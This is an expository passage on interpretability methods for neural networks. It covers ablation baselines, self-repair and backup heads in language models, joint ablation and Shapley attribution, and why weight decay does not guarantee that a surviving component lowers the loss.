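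Large doses under mean ablation come from pairs that the neuron barely distinguishes. If it activates at 5.0 on one statement and 5.5 on the other, and its average over the dataset is 4.5, the doses are +3 and −3. But the activation moves by only 0.5 and 1.0, so a large dose needn't do much damage. The dose measures how far a substitute lies from the normal value relative to the signal under study, and the harm also depends on how big that signal is.

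The scale is useful because later components respond to it regularly. The researchers measured how much 81 later neurons and other directions in the weights helped or hurt the right verdict at different doses. For 68 of them, the effect changed reliably with the dose, roughly in a straight line between −1 and +1. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the effects at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Below −1, the response levelled off. A single ablation measures only one point, so it can't show how the effect changes with dose.

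The evidence comes from one task and one answer position, and it concerns the gap between the logits for "true" and "false", not the training loss. The method also needs matched pairs, which most ordinary text doesn't provide. The warning about baselines doesn't depend on the straight line, though, because the dose formula is another way of writing the substitute value.

### Freezing everything outside a circuit

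*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a 2025 OpenAI paper by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, applies mean ablation to most of a network at once. The researchers trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the task loss at 0.15. They froze every neuron, attention channel and connection to the residual stream outside the circuit at its average over the training data.

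The frozen parts still output constant values, so a circuit can depend on them without including them. One of the group's measurements gives a small example. In the quotation-mark circuit, an attention head uses a query channel, part of what determines where the head attends, that seems to have the same value everywhere. Fixing the channel at a constant raised the loss on the training distribution by 0.000026 nats per token, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147. About 82% of its contribution therefore came from a constant, and mean ablation would miss that part.

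The three-component example suggests that this can leave erasers out of the pruned circuit. Suppose some part of the circuit uses x, so the writer has to stay. Freezing the eraser at −2 gives an error of only 1, whereas removing it gives an error of 5. A search that allows an error of 1 would therefore drop the eraser. If nothing in the circuit uses x, the search can freeze both the writer and the eraser, and their average outputs cancel. The reader then works perfectly, because no varying interference is left to erase. An eraser's absence from the pruned circuit is therefore not evidence that the full network could do without it.

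The pruning search can also miss components that adjust confidence. The pruned models were often badly calibrated, so Gao and colleagues fitted a scale and a shift to the final logits after pruning, though they weren't sure this step was principled. The fitted scale can replace any steady adjustment that a confidence neuron made in the full network, which makes the search less likely to keep the neuron.

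Ablation can also lead researchers to leave amplifying components out of a circuit. In the circuit that counts nested brackets, the third attention layer strengthens a signal that the second one writes. Setting the third layer's contribution to that signal to zero raised the loss on the training distribution by 0.004 nats per token, while replacing it with a rescaled copy of the second layer's signal raised the loss by 0.0007. The researchers therefore left the third layer out of the circuit and scaled up the second. This makes the diagram easier to understand, but it omits a component that lowers the loss by strengthening another component's output.

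Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing nodes at their means is a lenient test. A stricter test would let the irrelevant nodes take any value they take in training text, and early results showed that circuits passed it much less easily. So variation outside a circuit does disturb it. The disturbance may come partly from spoofing, caused by random values that contradict each other, and partly from ordinary interference that the full network's housekeeping would have removed. The experiment doesn't separate the two.

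They still preferred mean ablation to swapping in values from a matched prompt, because swapping leaves intact any information the two prompts share. In one task, the model must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping values between them doesn't affect the components that copy the name, even though the model needs those components to find the answer.

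The baseline also affects how complete a circuit appears. For circuits of 1,000 connections in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task, Li and Janson found that replacing everything outside the circuit with optimal constants gave 62% less divergence from the full model than using means, and 88% less than resampling.

### What to report with an estimate

A component's loss contribution is hard to interpret without its baseline. Zero and mean ablation are most informative together, because a large gap between them suggests that much of the contribution comes from the component's average output. The eraser contributes 5 under zero ablation and 1 under mean ablation, so 4 comes from its average output and 1 from variation around that average. In a language model this split is only approximate, since replacing the output with zero may also spoof later components.

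The eraser's measured contribution depends on the text on which we measure the loss and, under mean ablation, on the text that supplies the average. On prompts where x is always 3, the contribution is 9 under zero ablation, 1 under mean ablation if the average comes from general text, and 0 if it comes from those same prompts. Gao and colleagues averaged over the training data, Li and Janson over the task's prompts at each token position, and Gould and colleagues over the batch of text they were testing.

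An estimate of a component's contribution also needs a sign, which some measures can't provide. In the earlier copy-suppression example, lowering a token's probability from 0.8 to 0.6 reduced the average loss by 0.105 nats. A component that raises it from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore increases the loss by the same amount, so its contribution is −0.105. The KL divergence from the original predictions to the ablated ones is +0.092. KL divergence is never negative, so it makes any component that affects the output look useful. Li and Janson chose it partly because comparing two full sets of probabilities takes less data than scoring single tokens. It shows whether a component matters to the model's behaviour, but only the loss on the true next token can show whether the component helps.

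Finally, measuring small contributions takes a lot of text. Suppose the change in loss from an ablation has a standard deviation of 0.1 nats across tokens. Measuring an average change of 0.000147 nats, the size of the query channel's effect, with a standard error half that size would take about 1.9 million independent tokens. Tokens from the same passage aren't independent, so the real number would be higher. Resampling adds further noise from the choice of substitute text, which is why Gould and colleagues repeated the draw several times and averaged the results. A confidence interval from −0.001 to +0.001 nats only limits how much the component is likely to help or harm, under that baseline and on that text.

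## Redundancy and self-repair

Even with a suitable baseline and plenty of text, a removal effect of zero doesn't show that a component does nothing. Suppose two heads write the same correct answer and later components need only one of them. Removing either head leaves the loss unchanged, but removing both raises it. A researcher who removes one head at a time would call both loss-neutral. The result is the same if the second head writes nothing until the first is gone. Researchers call it self-repair when later components offset part of the increase in loss that an ablation would otherwise cause.

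### Causes that pass unnoticed

Philosophers of causation have long known this problem. If two stones hit a window together and either alone would have broken it, the breaking is overdetermined. If the first stone breaks the window and the second flies through the empty frame, the first has preempted the second. In both cases, the window would have broken even without the first stone.

In 1973 David Lewis defined an effect as causally dependent on a cause if it occurs when the cause does and would not have occurred without it. He held that dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research relies on this test and so misses causes that have substitutes. Ablation tests for dependence, so a clear effect is good evidence that a component contributes, but no effect is only weak evidence that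 it doesn't.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a more permissive test. As *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) explains, their theory also considers interventions that leave any set of other variables undisturbed. If we hold fixed that the second stone never touched the glass, the breaking depends on the first stone. In a network, this means removing a head while pinning its backup's output at the original value. Pinning every later component gives the head's direct effect, so a head with a total effect of zero can still pass the Halpern–Pearl test.

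Lewis also counted something as a cause if a chain of dependences links it to the effect, but such chains can mislead. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards them, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. In the earlier three-component example, the writer is like the boulder and the eraser is like the ducking. The correct output depends on the eraser, whose output depends on the writer, but the network does just as well without the writer.

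### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across self-repair while tracing the circuit for the indirect-object task. They had found three heads that copy the right name to the output, which they called name movers. To check that there were no others, they replaced the outputs of these three with averages from prompts that contained unrelated names. They expected the model to fail at the task, but the right name's logit lead over the wrong one fell by only 5%.

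After ablating the name movers, the researchers searched again for heads with a direct effect on the logits. They found replacements and labelled the eight strongest backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of these heads already behaved much like name movers, two attended to both names equally and copied both, and two copied the wrong name.

McDougall and colleagues later measured which heads did the repairing. For each head after the name movers, they compared its direct contribution to the right name's lead before the ablation, x, with its contribution afterwards, y. The head's share of the repair is

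(y − x) / Σ (y − x)

where the sum runs over all later components. The two suppressing heads, L10H7 and L11H10, accounted for 39%, since they suppress the name less once the copying stops.

According to McDougall and colleagues, when the name movers copy a name, the suppressing heads attend to it more and write against it, while the backup heads attend to it less and write in its favour. Ablating the name movers reverses both changes in attention, and each reversal helps the right name. The two kinds of head also seem to respond to different signals. Removing the name's unembedding direction from the change that reached the backup heads made little difference to most of them, so those heads must be responding to something else in the name movers' output.

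### The Hydra effect

Wang's group suspected that dropout had caused the redundancy, since training a network with random parts switched off favors the development of substitutes. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family model that DeepMind had trained without dropout. Dropout may still contribute in GPT-2, but it can't explain self-repair in general.

In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late MLP layers, which lowered the logit of the top-ranked token in the intact model, lowered it less when the attention layer promoting that token was ablated.

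To measure the whole response, McGrath's group added up the changes in direct effect across all later layers. If D(l) is layer l's direct effect on the token's logit in the intact model and D′(l) is its direct effect after the ablation, then

compensation = Σ over later layers [D′(l) − D(l)]

The group found that when a middle layer was ablated, compensation by later layers restored about 70% of the reduction in the logit. For example, if the ablated layer had supplied 2 logits, later layers would supply about 1.4 more than before, and the logit would fall by only 0.6. Compensation was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in how the network changed.

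The group used a toy model to separate two ways in which a removal effect can vanish. A component supplies a value u, and a later component responds to it. In the erasure version, the later component always subtracts whatever the first one supplied. In the self-repair version, it outputs nothing while the first component works and supplies u when the first component fails. Working out every combination of removals gives:

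| Components removed | Output with erasure | Output with self-repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | u |
| First | 0 | u |
| Later | u | u |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Removing only the first component leaves the output unchanged with both erasure and self-repair. With erasure, the two components have no combined effect on the output, while with self-repair they supply all of it. Removing only the later component distinguishes the two cases because it changes the output only with erasure. With self-repair, both components must be removed together to show that the pair matters.

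### LayerNorm and anti-erasure

The experiments so far used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath's group ablated whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text, up to a million tokens per model. They defined

self-repair = (change in the correct token's logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

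"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found self-repair in many later layers across several model families when individual attention heads were removed, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a head that had promoted the correct token raised that token's logit. The paper concluded that no single mechanism was likely to explain all of the self-repair.

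The final LayerNorm also contributes to self-repair. It caused the self-repair of some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no later head or neuron could compensate for them. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, so the LayerNorm divides by a smaller number, which enlarges the remaining logits. Among the 2% of tokens where one Pythia-160M head had its largest direct effect, this divisor shrank on 91% under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

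Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm restores around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. They treat the figure as rough, partly because they had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100. They also describe it as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head's direct effect is 1 logit and self-repair restores 0.6, of which LayerNorm supplies 0.3, then LayerNorm restores 30% of the direct effect but accounts for half of the repair.

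Restoring the right token's logit doesn't necessarily restore the loss, either. LayerNorm enlarges the logits of wrong tokens along with the right one, so this form of repair raises the loss where the rest of the network gives a wrong token a higher logit than the right one.

Self-repair also comes from neurons that partly cancel what a head writes. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron, responding to the head, subtracts 0.7x. The head's direct effect is x, but removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. When they ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M, the neuron that contributed most to self-repair usually had a negative direct effect before the ablation and a less negative one afterwards.

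A few neurons account for much of this repair on any given token. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the neuron that contributed most offset the loss of at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. But different neurons contribute on different text. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

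Rushing and Nanda also tentatively explain why backup heads exist. Several heads may be able to do the same task, and the earliest one does it and leaves a signal that it is done. The backup name movers do copy names in more general text. They also began copying names in the indirect-object task when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. The explanation doesn't fit every head, since induction heads don't seem to be repaired. But it suggests that a backup can look useless on one kind of prompt while reducing the loss on others. Such a head would not be a pure spare, which weight decay might have been expected to remove.

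### Counterweights and the affine law

Ahmad and colleagues argue that later components already respond to the signal in the intact model, usually by opposing it, and that ablation merely lifts that opposition rather than triggering a reaction to damage. To test this, they used the dose scale described earlier, on which the main neurons carry their normal signal at λ = 1, no signal at 0 and the opposite signal at −1. As λ falls, a component with a standing response should change steadily, while one that switches on after damage should stay flat and then jump.

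The nearly straight-line responses reported earlier therefore point to a standing response. Ahmad's group calls the relationship an affine law, where E is a later component's contribution to the right verdict's lead:

E(λ) = own + γ · λ

Here "own" is the contribution that doesn't depend on the main neurons, and γ is the strength of the response to them. A component is a counterweight if γ is negative and a relay if it is positive. Of the 81 components, 68 had a reliable slope, and of those, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays.

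For one neuron in Mistral-7B, "own" is −0.39 and γ is −0.40, so in the intact model it lowers the right verdict's lead by 0.79 logits. At λ = 0 it lowers the lead by 0.39, and at λ = −1 it has almost no effect. An experimenter who removed the main neurons' signal (λ = 0) would record a gain of 0.40 logits and might call it compensation, although the neuron still lowers the lead, only by less. When λ was moved further below −1, the neuron's effect became positive and it supported the right verdict.

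A "counterweight" can still support the right answer. Its negative slope, γ, means only that its contribution increases as the main signal weakens. For example, one direction in a Mistral attention head has an "own" value of 0.30 and a γ of −0.08, so it supports the right verdict by about 0.22 logits in the intact model, and by more when the main signal is weaker.

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on the indirect-object circuit, varying the signal in two of the three name movers. Ten heads in the published circuit come late enough to respond. Seven of them followed the law, all as counterweights, and five of those seven were backup name movers. L10H7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, seven times the next largest. Two other backup heads hardly responded. The remaining head, L11H10, had a curved response, which became a straight line when they controlled L10H7 as well.

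This account conflicts with Rushing and Nanda's view that self-repair has no single explanation, and with the finding by McDougall's group that backup and suppressing heads work differently. The second conflict is partly a matter of description. A suppressing head that attends less to a name and a backup head that attends more to it can both have negative slopes. The law describes how a head's contribution varies with the signal, so heads with different mechanisms can follow the same law.

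The two estimates for LayerNorm also needn't conflict, because they come from different interventions. Ahmad's group found that rescaling could explain at most 4.5% of the change in three neurons it examined closely. It replaced the main neurons' values with other values, which doesn't generally reduce the residual stream's norm as deletion does. The group says that experiments that delete components still need to control for LayerNorm, so its low figure is no reason to discount Rushing and Nanda's 30%.

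The main experiment relies on a single true-or-false task and covers only components whose weights pointed to words about truth or falsity. The indirect-object test adds only ten heads in one small model. The straight line is also an approximation. A quadratic curve fitted to the same three doses predicted the two intermediate doses with about a sixth of the line's squared error. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out the possibility that a component with almost no response in the intact model switches on under ablation.

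### Joint ablation

The most direct remedy for redundancy is to remove the suspected substitutes together. If L(−A, −B) is the loss without components A and B, their joint contribution is

L(−A, −B) − L

For the two duplicate heads at the start of this section, this is positive even though each separate contribution is zero.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied joint ablation to the indirect-object task. Removing the three name-mover heads changed the correct name's lead, originally 2.57 logits, by 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects.

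The hard part is knowing which components to remove together. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact model, with the same activations, the same gradients and the same single-ablation effect of zero. The proof shows only that such networks are possible. The slopes that Ahmad's group measured suggest that several of GPT-2's backups are not completely dormant.

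Their solution is to remove the known components first and then test every other head for an increase in importance:

score = (size of the head's effect with the known components removed) − (size of its effect in the intact model)

This takes about two runs of the network per head, instead of a run for every combination. Given one of the eight documented backups and one other head at random, the score ranked the backup higher 94% of the time. The best standard method that uses only the intact model did so 67% of the time. When the researchers instead removed other trios of heads whose removal did similar damage, the score's success rate fell to 40%, slightly below chance. The score therefore detects substitutes for the particular heads removed, not heads that become important after any damage.

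Joint ablation can still miss redundancy if nobody tests the right set of heads. Wang's group compared its circuit with the full model while removing the same heads from both. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads produced only small differences. A search for bad cases found sets whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the model's original lead. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes, so knowing what each head does would not have identified them.

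### Shapley values

Joint ablation measures what a group of components contributes but doesn't divide the total among them. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to share out the gains of a cooperative game, gives a way to divide it. Researchers remove all the components, put them back one at a time, and record how much each one lowers the loss. A component's Shapley value is the average of these reductions over every possible order.

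In the earlier example, the loss is 9 with neither the eraser nor the reader, 9 with only the eraser, 5 with only the reader, and 0 with both.

| Order of return | Reduction from eraser | Reduction from reader |
|---|---|---|
| Eraser, then reader | 0 | 9 |
| Reader, then eraser | 5 | 4 |
| Average | 2.5 | 6.5 |

The values sum to 9, the full reduction, whereas the separate removal effects of 5 and 9 sum to 14. The 4 units that the reader contributes on its own go to the reader, and the two components split the 5 units that require both.

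Once the researcher has chosen the components, the baseline and the text, the Shapley value determines each component's share of their joint contribution to the loss. The shares always add up to the whole contribution, and interchangeable components get equal shares. If two duplicate heads together lower the loss by 1, each gets 0.5, although removing either one alone has no effect.

The equal split is a convention, because nothing in the network makes the eraser responsible for 2.5 of the shared 5 units rather than 1 or 4. The rule also gives a completely dormant backup half the credit for a task that the main head performs alone in the intact network. That may be reasonable for someone who wants to know which components the network can do without, but it poorly describes how the network computed its answer.

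The shares also depend on which components are included in the calculation. The calculation above keeps the writer in place throughout. If the writer can also be removed and put back, the shares become −0.83 for the writer, 1.67 for the eraser and 8.17 for the reader, which still sum to 9. The eraser's share falls because the eraser has no use when it is put back while the writer is missing. If the writer is put back later, the eraser then prevents harm that the calculation does not attribute to any component.

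Calculating exact Shapley values for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small would require the loss for about 2 × 10⁴³ different sets of heads, so researchers have to estimate the values from a sample of the orders in which heads can be added. Even an exact value of zero wouldn't prove that a component has no effect. For example, a component might lower the loss by 1 when a second component is present and raise it by 1 when the second is absent. Its Shapley value would be zero, but removing it from the full network would raise the loss by 1.

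## The argument that weight decay leaves only useful components

Ablation experiments test one set of components at a time and can miss components that have substitutes. Weight decay seems to offer a shortcut, because a weight can keep its size only if the gradient of the loss keeps pushing it back up. If so, whatever survives training must be lowering the loss, and nobody needs to run an experiment to find out. Set out by premises, the argument is:

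- Training performs gradient descent on L + (λ/2)‖w‖², the training loss plus a penalty on squared weights.
- Training continues until the weights reach a stationary point, where the gradient of this objective is zero.
- At a stationary point, every component with nonzero weights has a positive marginal contribution, which means that the loss would fall if the component were slightly stronger.
- If a component has a positive marginal contribution, the loss would rise without it.

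It follows that every component with nonzero weights lowers the loss, including every housekeeping component.

The assumptions about training hold only approximately, and the next section examines how they fail. For example, Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025) note in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* that weight decay and the squared penalty are equivalent under gradient descent but not under newer training methods such as Adam. If training is ideal, the claim about marginal contributions follows by simple calculus, but the last step, from strengthening a component slightly to removing it, still does not follow.

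### From a single weight to a neuron

The penalty (λ/2)w² on a weight w has the gradient λw. At a stationary point, this cancels the gradient of the loss:

∂L/∂w = −λw

Now multiply the weight by a factor g. At g = 1, the loss changes at the rate w · ∂L/∂w, so

marginal contribution = −w · ∂L/∂w = λw²

This is positive whether w is positive or negative. If λ is 0.1 and w is −0.5, for example, the marginal contribution is 0.025, so making the weight 1% stronger would lower the loss by about 0.00025. For a component with many weights, the same steps give

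−w · ∇L = λ‖w‖²

where w is now the list of all the component's weights and ‖w‖² is the sum of their squares.

Scaling a component's weights isn't always the same as scaling its output, so the result needs some care. Take a ReLU neuron with input weights a, bias b and output weights u. On input x, it writes

u · ReLU(a·x + b)

Multiplying u by g multiplies the output by g, so the neuron's marginal contribution is λ‖u‖². Multiplying both a and b by a positive g has exactly the same effect, because ReLU(gz) = g · ReLU(z). The marginal contribution is therefore also λ(‖a‖² + b²), if weight decay applies to the bias. The two expressions describe the same change to the network, so they must be equal:

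‖u‖² = ‖a‖² + b²

A researcher can check this from the weights alone. If the two sides differ for some neuron, the network isn't at a stationary point.

Many transformers use smoother activation functions than ReLU. With these, scaling a neuron's input weights changes the shape of its response as well as the size, so only the result for the output weights gives the marginal contribution. An attention head's output is proportional to both its value matrix and its output matrix. At a stationary point, the head's marginal contribution is λ times the sum of the squared entries of either matrix, so the two sums must be equal.

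The same reasoning works for some entire networks. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) considers networks in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by cᴰ, where D is a fixed number. At c = 1, the derivative of the output with respect to c is D times the output. Together with the stationarity condition, this implies that scaling up the whole output would reduce the loss at the rate λ‖w‖²/D. Weight decay therefore keeps these networks' outputs slightly below the size that would minimise the training loss. Transformers don't have this scaling property exactly, partly because of their normalisation steps.

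### The Features at Convergence Theorem

Features in superposition are directions, not single neurons, so it would help to have a version of the result for directions. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derive one for any weight matrix W. Let h be the vector that W multiplies, ℓ the loss on one training example, and ∇ₕℓ the gradient of that loss with respect to h, counting only the route through W. At a stationary point,

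WᵀW = −(1/λ) · average of (∇ₕℓ)hᵀ

The proof takes two steps. Write q for the gradient of ℓ with respect to the product Wh. Stationarity means that

λW + average of q hᵀ = 0

Multiply on the left by Wᵀ. By the chain rule, Wᵀq is ∇ₕℓ, and rearranging gives the theorem.

To see what this implies for a single direction, pick any vector v of length 1 and multiply by it on both sides:

λ‖Wv‖² = −average of (v·h)(v·∇ₕℓ)

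The right-hand side is the rate at which the loss falls as we amplify the part of h along v, just before it enters W. So the marginal contribution is positive for every direction the matrix reads. Boix-Adsera's group also proves a backward form, for WWᵀ, which gives the same result for every direction the matrix writes to.

They tested the theorem on ReLU networks with five hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits and small photographs with a weight decay of 0.0001. Once the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, the two sides of the equation were highly correlated across the layers. In deep networks without nonlinear functions, the cosine similarity between the two sides was at least 0.999.

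However, the correlation was low for most of the training run on photographs and rose sharply only towards the end. The theorem describes a network that has finished training and may not accurately describe one that is still training. Correlation and cosine similarity also do not depend on overall scale, so these tests confirm the pattern of the weights but not the factor 1/λ, which sets the size of the marginal contributions.

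A further experiment compared the theorem with an older conjecture, that a matrix's weights are largest along the directions to which the output is most sensitive. The network had to learn

0.02 · x₁x₂ + x₃x₄

but its input was (1, 1, 0, 0) in all but about one case in 100,000. The theorem's prediction had a cosine similarity of 0.994 with the actual weights, compared with less than 0.068 for the conjecture. In theory, most of the weight in such a network goes to the last two inputs, since the product x₃x₄ has 50 times the coefficient, even though those inputs are nearly always zero. Large weights are therefore no sign that a network uses a computation often.

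### Inferring importance from weight norm

Researchers have used the argument to decide which neurons to study. Entropy neurons have long output vectors, which weight decay penalizes, but the unembedding maps these vectors nearly to zero, so the neurons appear useless. Stolfo and colleagues reasoned that training with weight decay would not have preserved such neurons if they did nothing. They concluded that the neurons were probably important and must do something other than write directly to the logits. That led them to the final LayerNorm, where they found the mechanism described earlier.

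The inference was a useful guide to research. It also gives a reason to think the neurons lower the loss on average. The group's ablations don't provide one, because they recorded the size of each change in loss regardless of direction.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) had already applied the same reasoning, with mixed success. It examined the neurons with the largest weights because "they come at a higher cost", and found that most were relatively uninteresting and mostly responded to the token that marks the start of a text. But the neuron with the 15th-largest weights in one version of GPT-2 Medium was an entropy neuron.

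A neuron that responds only to the start of a text could still be useful. Some of these neurons might help produce the massive activations that other models need, though the paper didn't test this.

Large weights don't identify every entropy neuron either. *Context Copying Modulation* reports that the entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B, unlike those in GPT-2, have shorter output vectors than other neurons, so a search limited to neurons with large weights would have missed them. This is compatible with the stationarity result, which implies only that such neurons have small marginal contributions, not that they matter little.

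### A useful weight with a small marginal contribution

A network with one weight shows how much the marginal contribution can leave out. Let the loss be

L = ½(w − 1)²

with λ = 0.1. The loss is lowest at w = 1, but weight decay pulls the weight towards zero. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, proves that for a loss of the form (a/2)(w − c)², gradient descent with constant weight decay settles at

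w = ac/(a + λ)

Here a and c are both 1, so w settles at 1/1.1, or 0.909. The loss there is 0.004.

The marginal contribution is λw², or 0.083. This is how much the loss would rise between w = 0.909 and w = 0 if the slope stayed constant. The actual loss at w = 0 is 0.5, so removing the weight raises the loss by 0.496, six times the estimate. The slope is gentle at w = 0.909 because the weight is already close to its best value, and it gets steeper as w shrinks.

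The gap widens as weight decay gets weaker:

| λ | Settled weight | Marginal contribution | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.083 | 0.496 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.0098 | 0.49995 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The weight performs the same function in every row. With no weight decay, its marginal contribution is zero, which makes it loss-neutral at the margin, yet removing it increases the loss more than in any other row. At a stationary point, the marginal contribution measures the pull of weight decay that the loss gradient must balance, not how much the network depends on the component.

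Apte's own proposal leads to the same conclusion. It reduces weight decay as the learning rate falls, so that training approaches a stationary point of the loss itself under certain conditions. If training ran to convergence, every marginal contribution would approach zero. In a language model with about 932 million parameters, this schedule reached the standard method's best validation loss in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000.

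For a loss that is quadratic in the weight, with curvature h, we can write the cost of removal exactly:

cost of removal = λw² + ½hw²

The first term is the marginal contribution. The second depends on how sharply the loss curves, which can vary greatly from one weight to another. Suppose λ is 0.001, one weight is 1 with a curvature of 0.01, and another is 0.1 with a curvature of 10. Removing the large weight raises the loss by 0.006, and removing the small one raises it by 0.05, about eight times as much, even though the large weight has 100 times the marginal contribution.

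We should therefore expect only a loose relationship between the size of a weight and its importance. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested for a relationship in three kinds of image classifier. They set individual weights to zero, ranked them by the effect on accuracy, and compared this ranking with a ranking by size. The top tenths of the two rankings shared at most about 25% of their weights, compared with about 10% for unrelated rankings.

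Accuracy was much more sensitive to changes in the large weights as a group than to changes in the small ones. When Chen's group added the same small amount to every weight in the largest tenth of one network, accuracy fell by 45 percentage points. The same change lowered accuracy by 6 points when applied to a random tenth and by about 1 point when applied to the smallest tenth.

This is evidence against treating large weights as the important ones, but it isn't a direct test of the weight-decay argument. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy instead of loss, and they don't report using weight decay. They also warn that removing a single weight from a large network changes accuracy by little more than noise, which alone would reduce the overlap.

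### Redundant copies

One might expect weight decay to eliminate spare copies, since each one adds to the penalty. A penalty on squared weights does the opposite. Suppose two weights, u and v, do the same job:

L = ½(u + v − 1)²

With λ = 0.1, each weight settles at 1/2.1, or 0.476, and together they supply 0.952. A single weight of 0.952 would give the same loss but incur a penalty of 0.045, whereas the two smaller weights incur a total of only 0.023. Splitting the same sum across two weights lowers the penalty because weight decay penalises the square of each weight.

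Removing one copy raises the loss by 0.136 and removing both raises it by 0.499. The separate costs sum to only 0.272, and with more copies the shortfall grows quickly:

| Copies | Each settles at | Cost of removing one | Cost of removing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.496 | 0.496 |
| 2 | 0.476 | 0.136 | 0.499 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.0059 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.00006 | 0.500 |

If there are 100 copies, a researcher could easily mistake any one of them for a loss-neutral component, but each makes a small positive marginal contribution, as the stationarity result requires.

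These copies all work at the same time, unlike the dormant backups discussed under self-repair. A component that never affects the training loss has no gradient to oppose weight decay, so its weights would be zero at a stationary point. If a backup head keeps its weights in a fully trained network, it should be doing something useful on some of the training text.

### A harmful weight with a positive marginal contribution

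In the examples so far, the marginal contribution was too small but had the right sign. The sign can also be wrong. Let

L = 5w²(w − 1)² + 0.2w²

again with λ = 0.1, so that the objective is L + 0.05w². The first term of L is zero at w = 0 and at w = 1 but positive in between. The second term makes the loss rise with the size of the weight.

| w | Loss | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.191 |
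| 0.556 | 0.367 | 0.382 |
| 0.944 | 0.192 | 0.237 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.250 |

The objective has a local minimum at w = 0.944, separated from zero by a peak at w = 0.556. If w starts above 0.556 and training takes small steps, w settles at 0.944.

At that point the marginal contribution is λw², or 0.089. Strengthening the weight slightly would lower the loss, but by at most 0.0006, at a value of 0.956. Removing the weight would lower the loss by 0.192, to zero, even though the weight satisfies all of the argument's conditions on training.

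Weight decay leaves this weight in place because each step depends only on how the objective changes near the current weight, not on the objective's value at zero. To reach zero from 0.944, the weight would have to pass through values at which the objective is higher.

Neural networks trained with a squared penalty can have suboptimal local minima. Boursier and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, trained on n examples with d inputs each. They proved that nearly all regions of the space of weights are free of such minima if the number of neurons is at least on the order of the smaller of nᵈ and 2ⁿ. They also showed that some datasets require a network this wide. Without the penalty, about n/d neurons are enough. For 20 examples with three inputs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is 8,000 neurons with the penalty and 7 without.

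Even a wide network can end at one of these minima when training starts from small weights. But in the cases Boursier and colleagues describe, the network may fit the training data perfectly and merely use larger weights than it needs. When the loss is already close to zero, removing a component can't lower it much. These results show that training can get stuck in the way the example requires, but they don't show that it usually produces harmful components.

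### The missing premise

The argument needs a premise that connects the slope of the loss at a component's trained strength to the effect of removing the component. L(g) is the loss when the component's output is multiplied by g, so g = 0 again means removal.

One sufficient premise is that L(g) is convex between 0 and 1, meaning that the curve never bends downwards. A convex curve lies on or above its tangent, so

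L(0) − L(1) ≥ marginal contribution

The cost of removal is then at least λ‖u‖² for a neuron with output weights u. Both quadratic examples satisfy this premise.

The conclusion also follows if training has found the best strength for the component, meaning that no g from 0 to 1 gives a lower objective than g = 1. Removing the component then can't lower the objective. Since removal reduces the penalty by (λ/2)‖u‖², it must raise the loss by at least that much. Neither premise holds for the harmful weight, because its loss curve has a hump and the objective is lower at zero.

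Training does not guarantee either premise. Both are weaker than requiring the whole network to be at its global minimum, since they concern only one component, with all other weights held at their trained values. But the loss can still change in complicated ways as that component is scaled down, because the output of every later component changes too.

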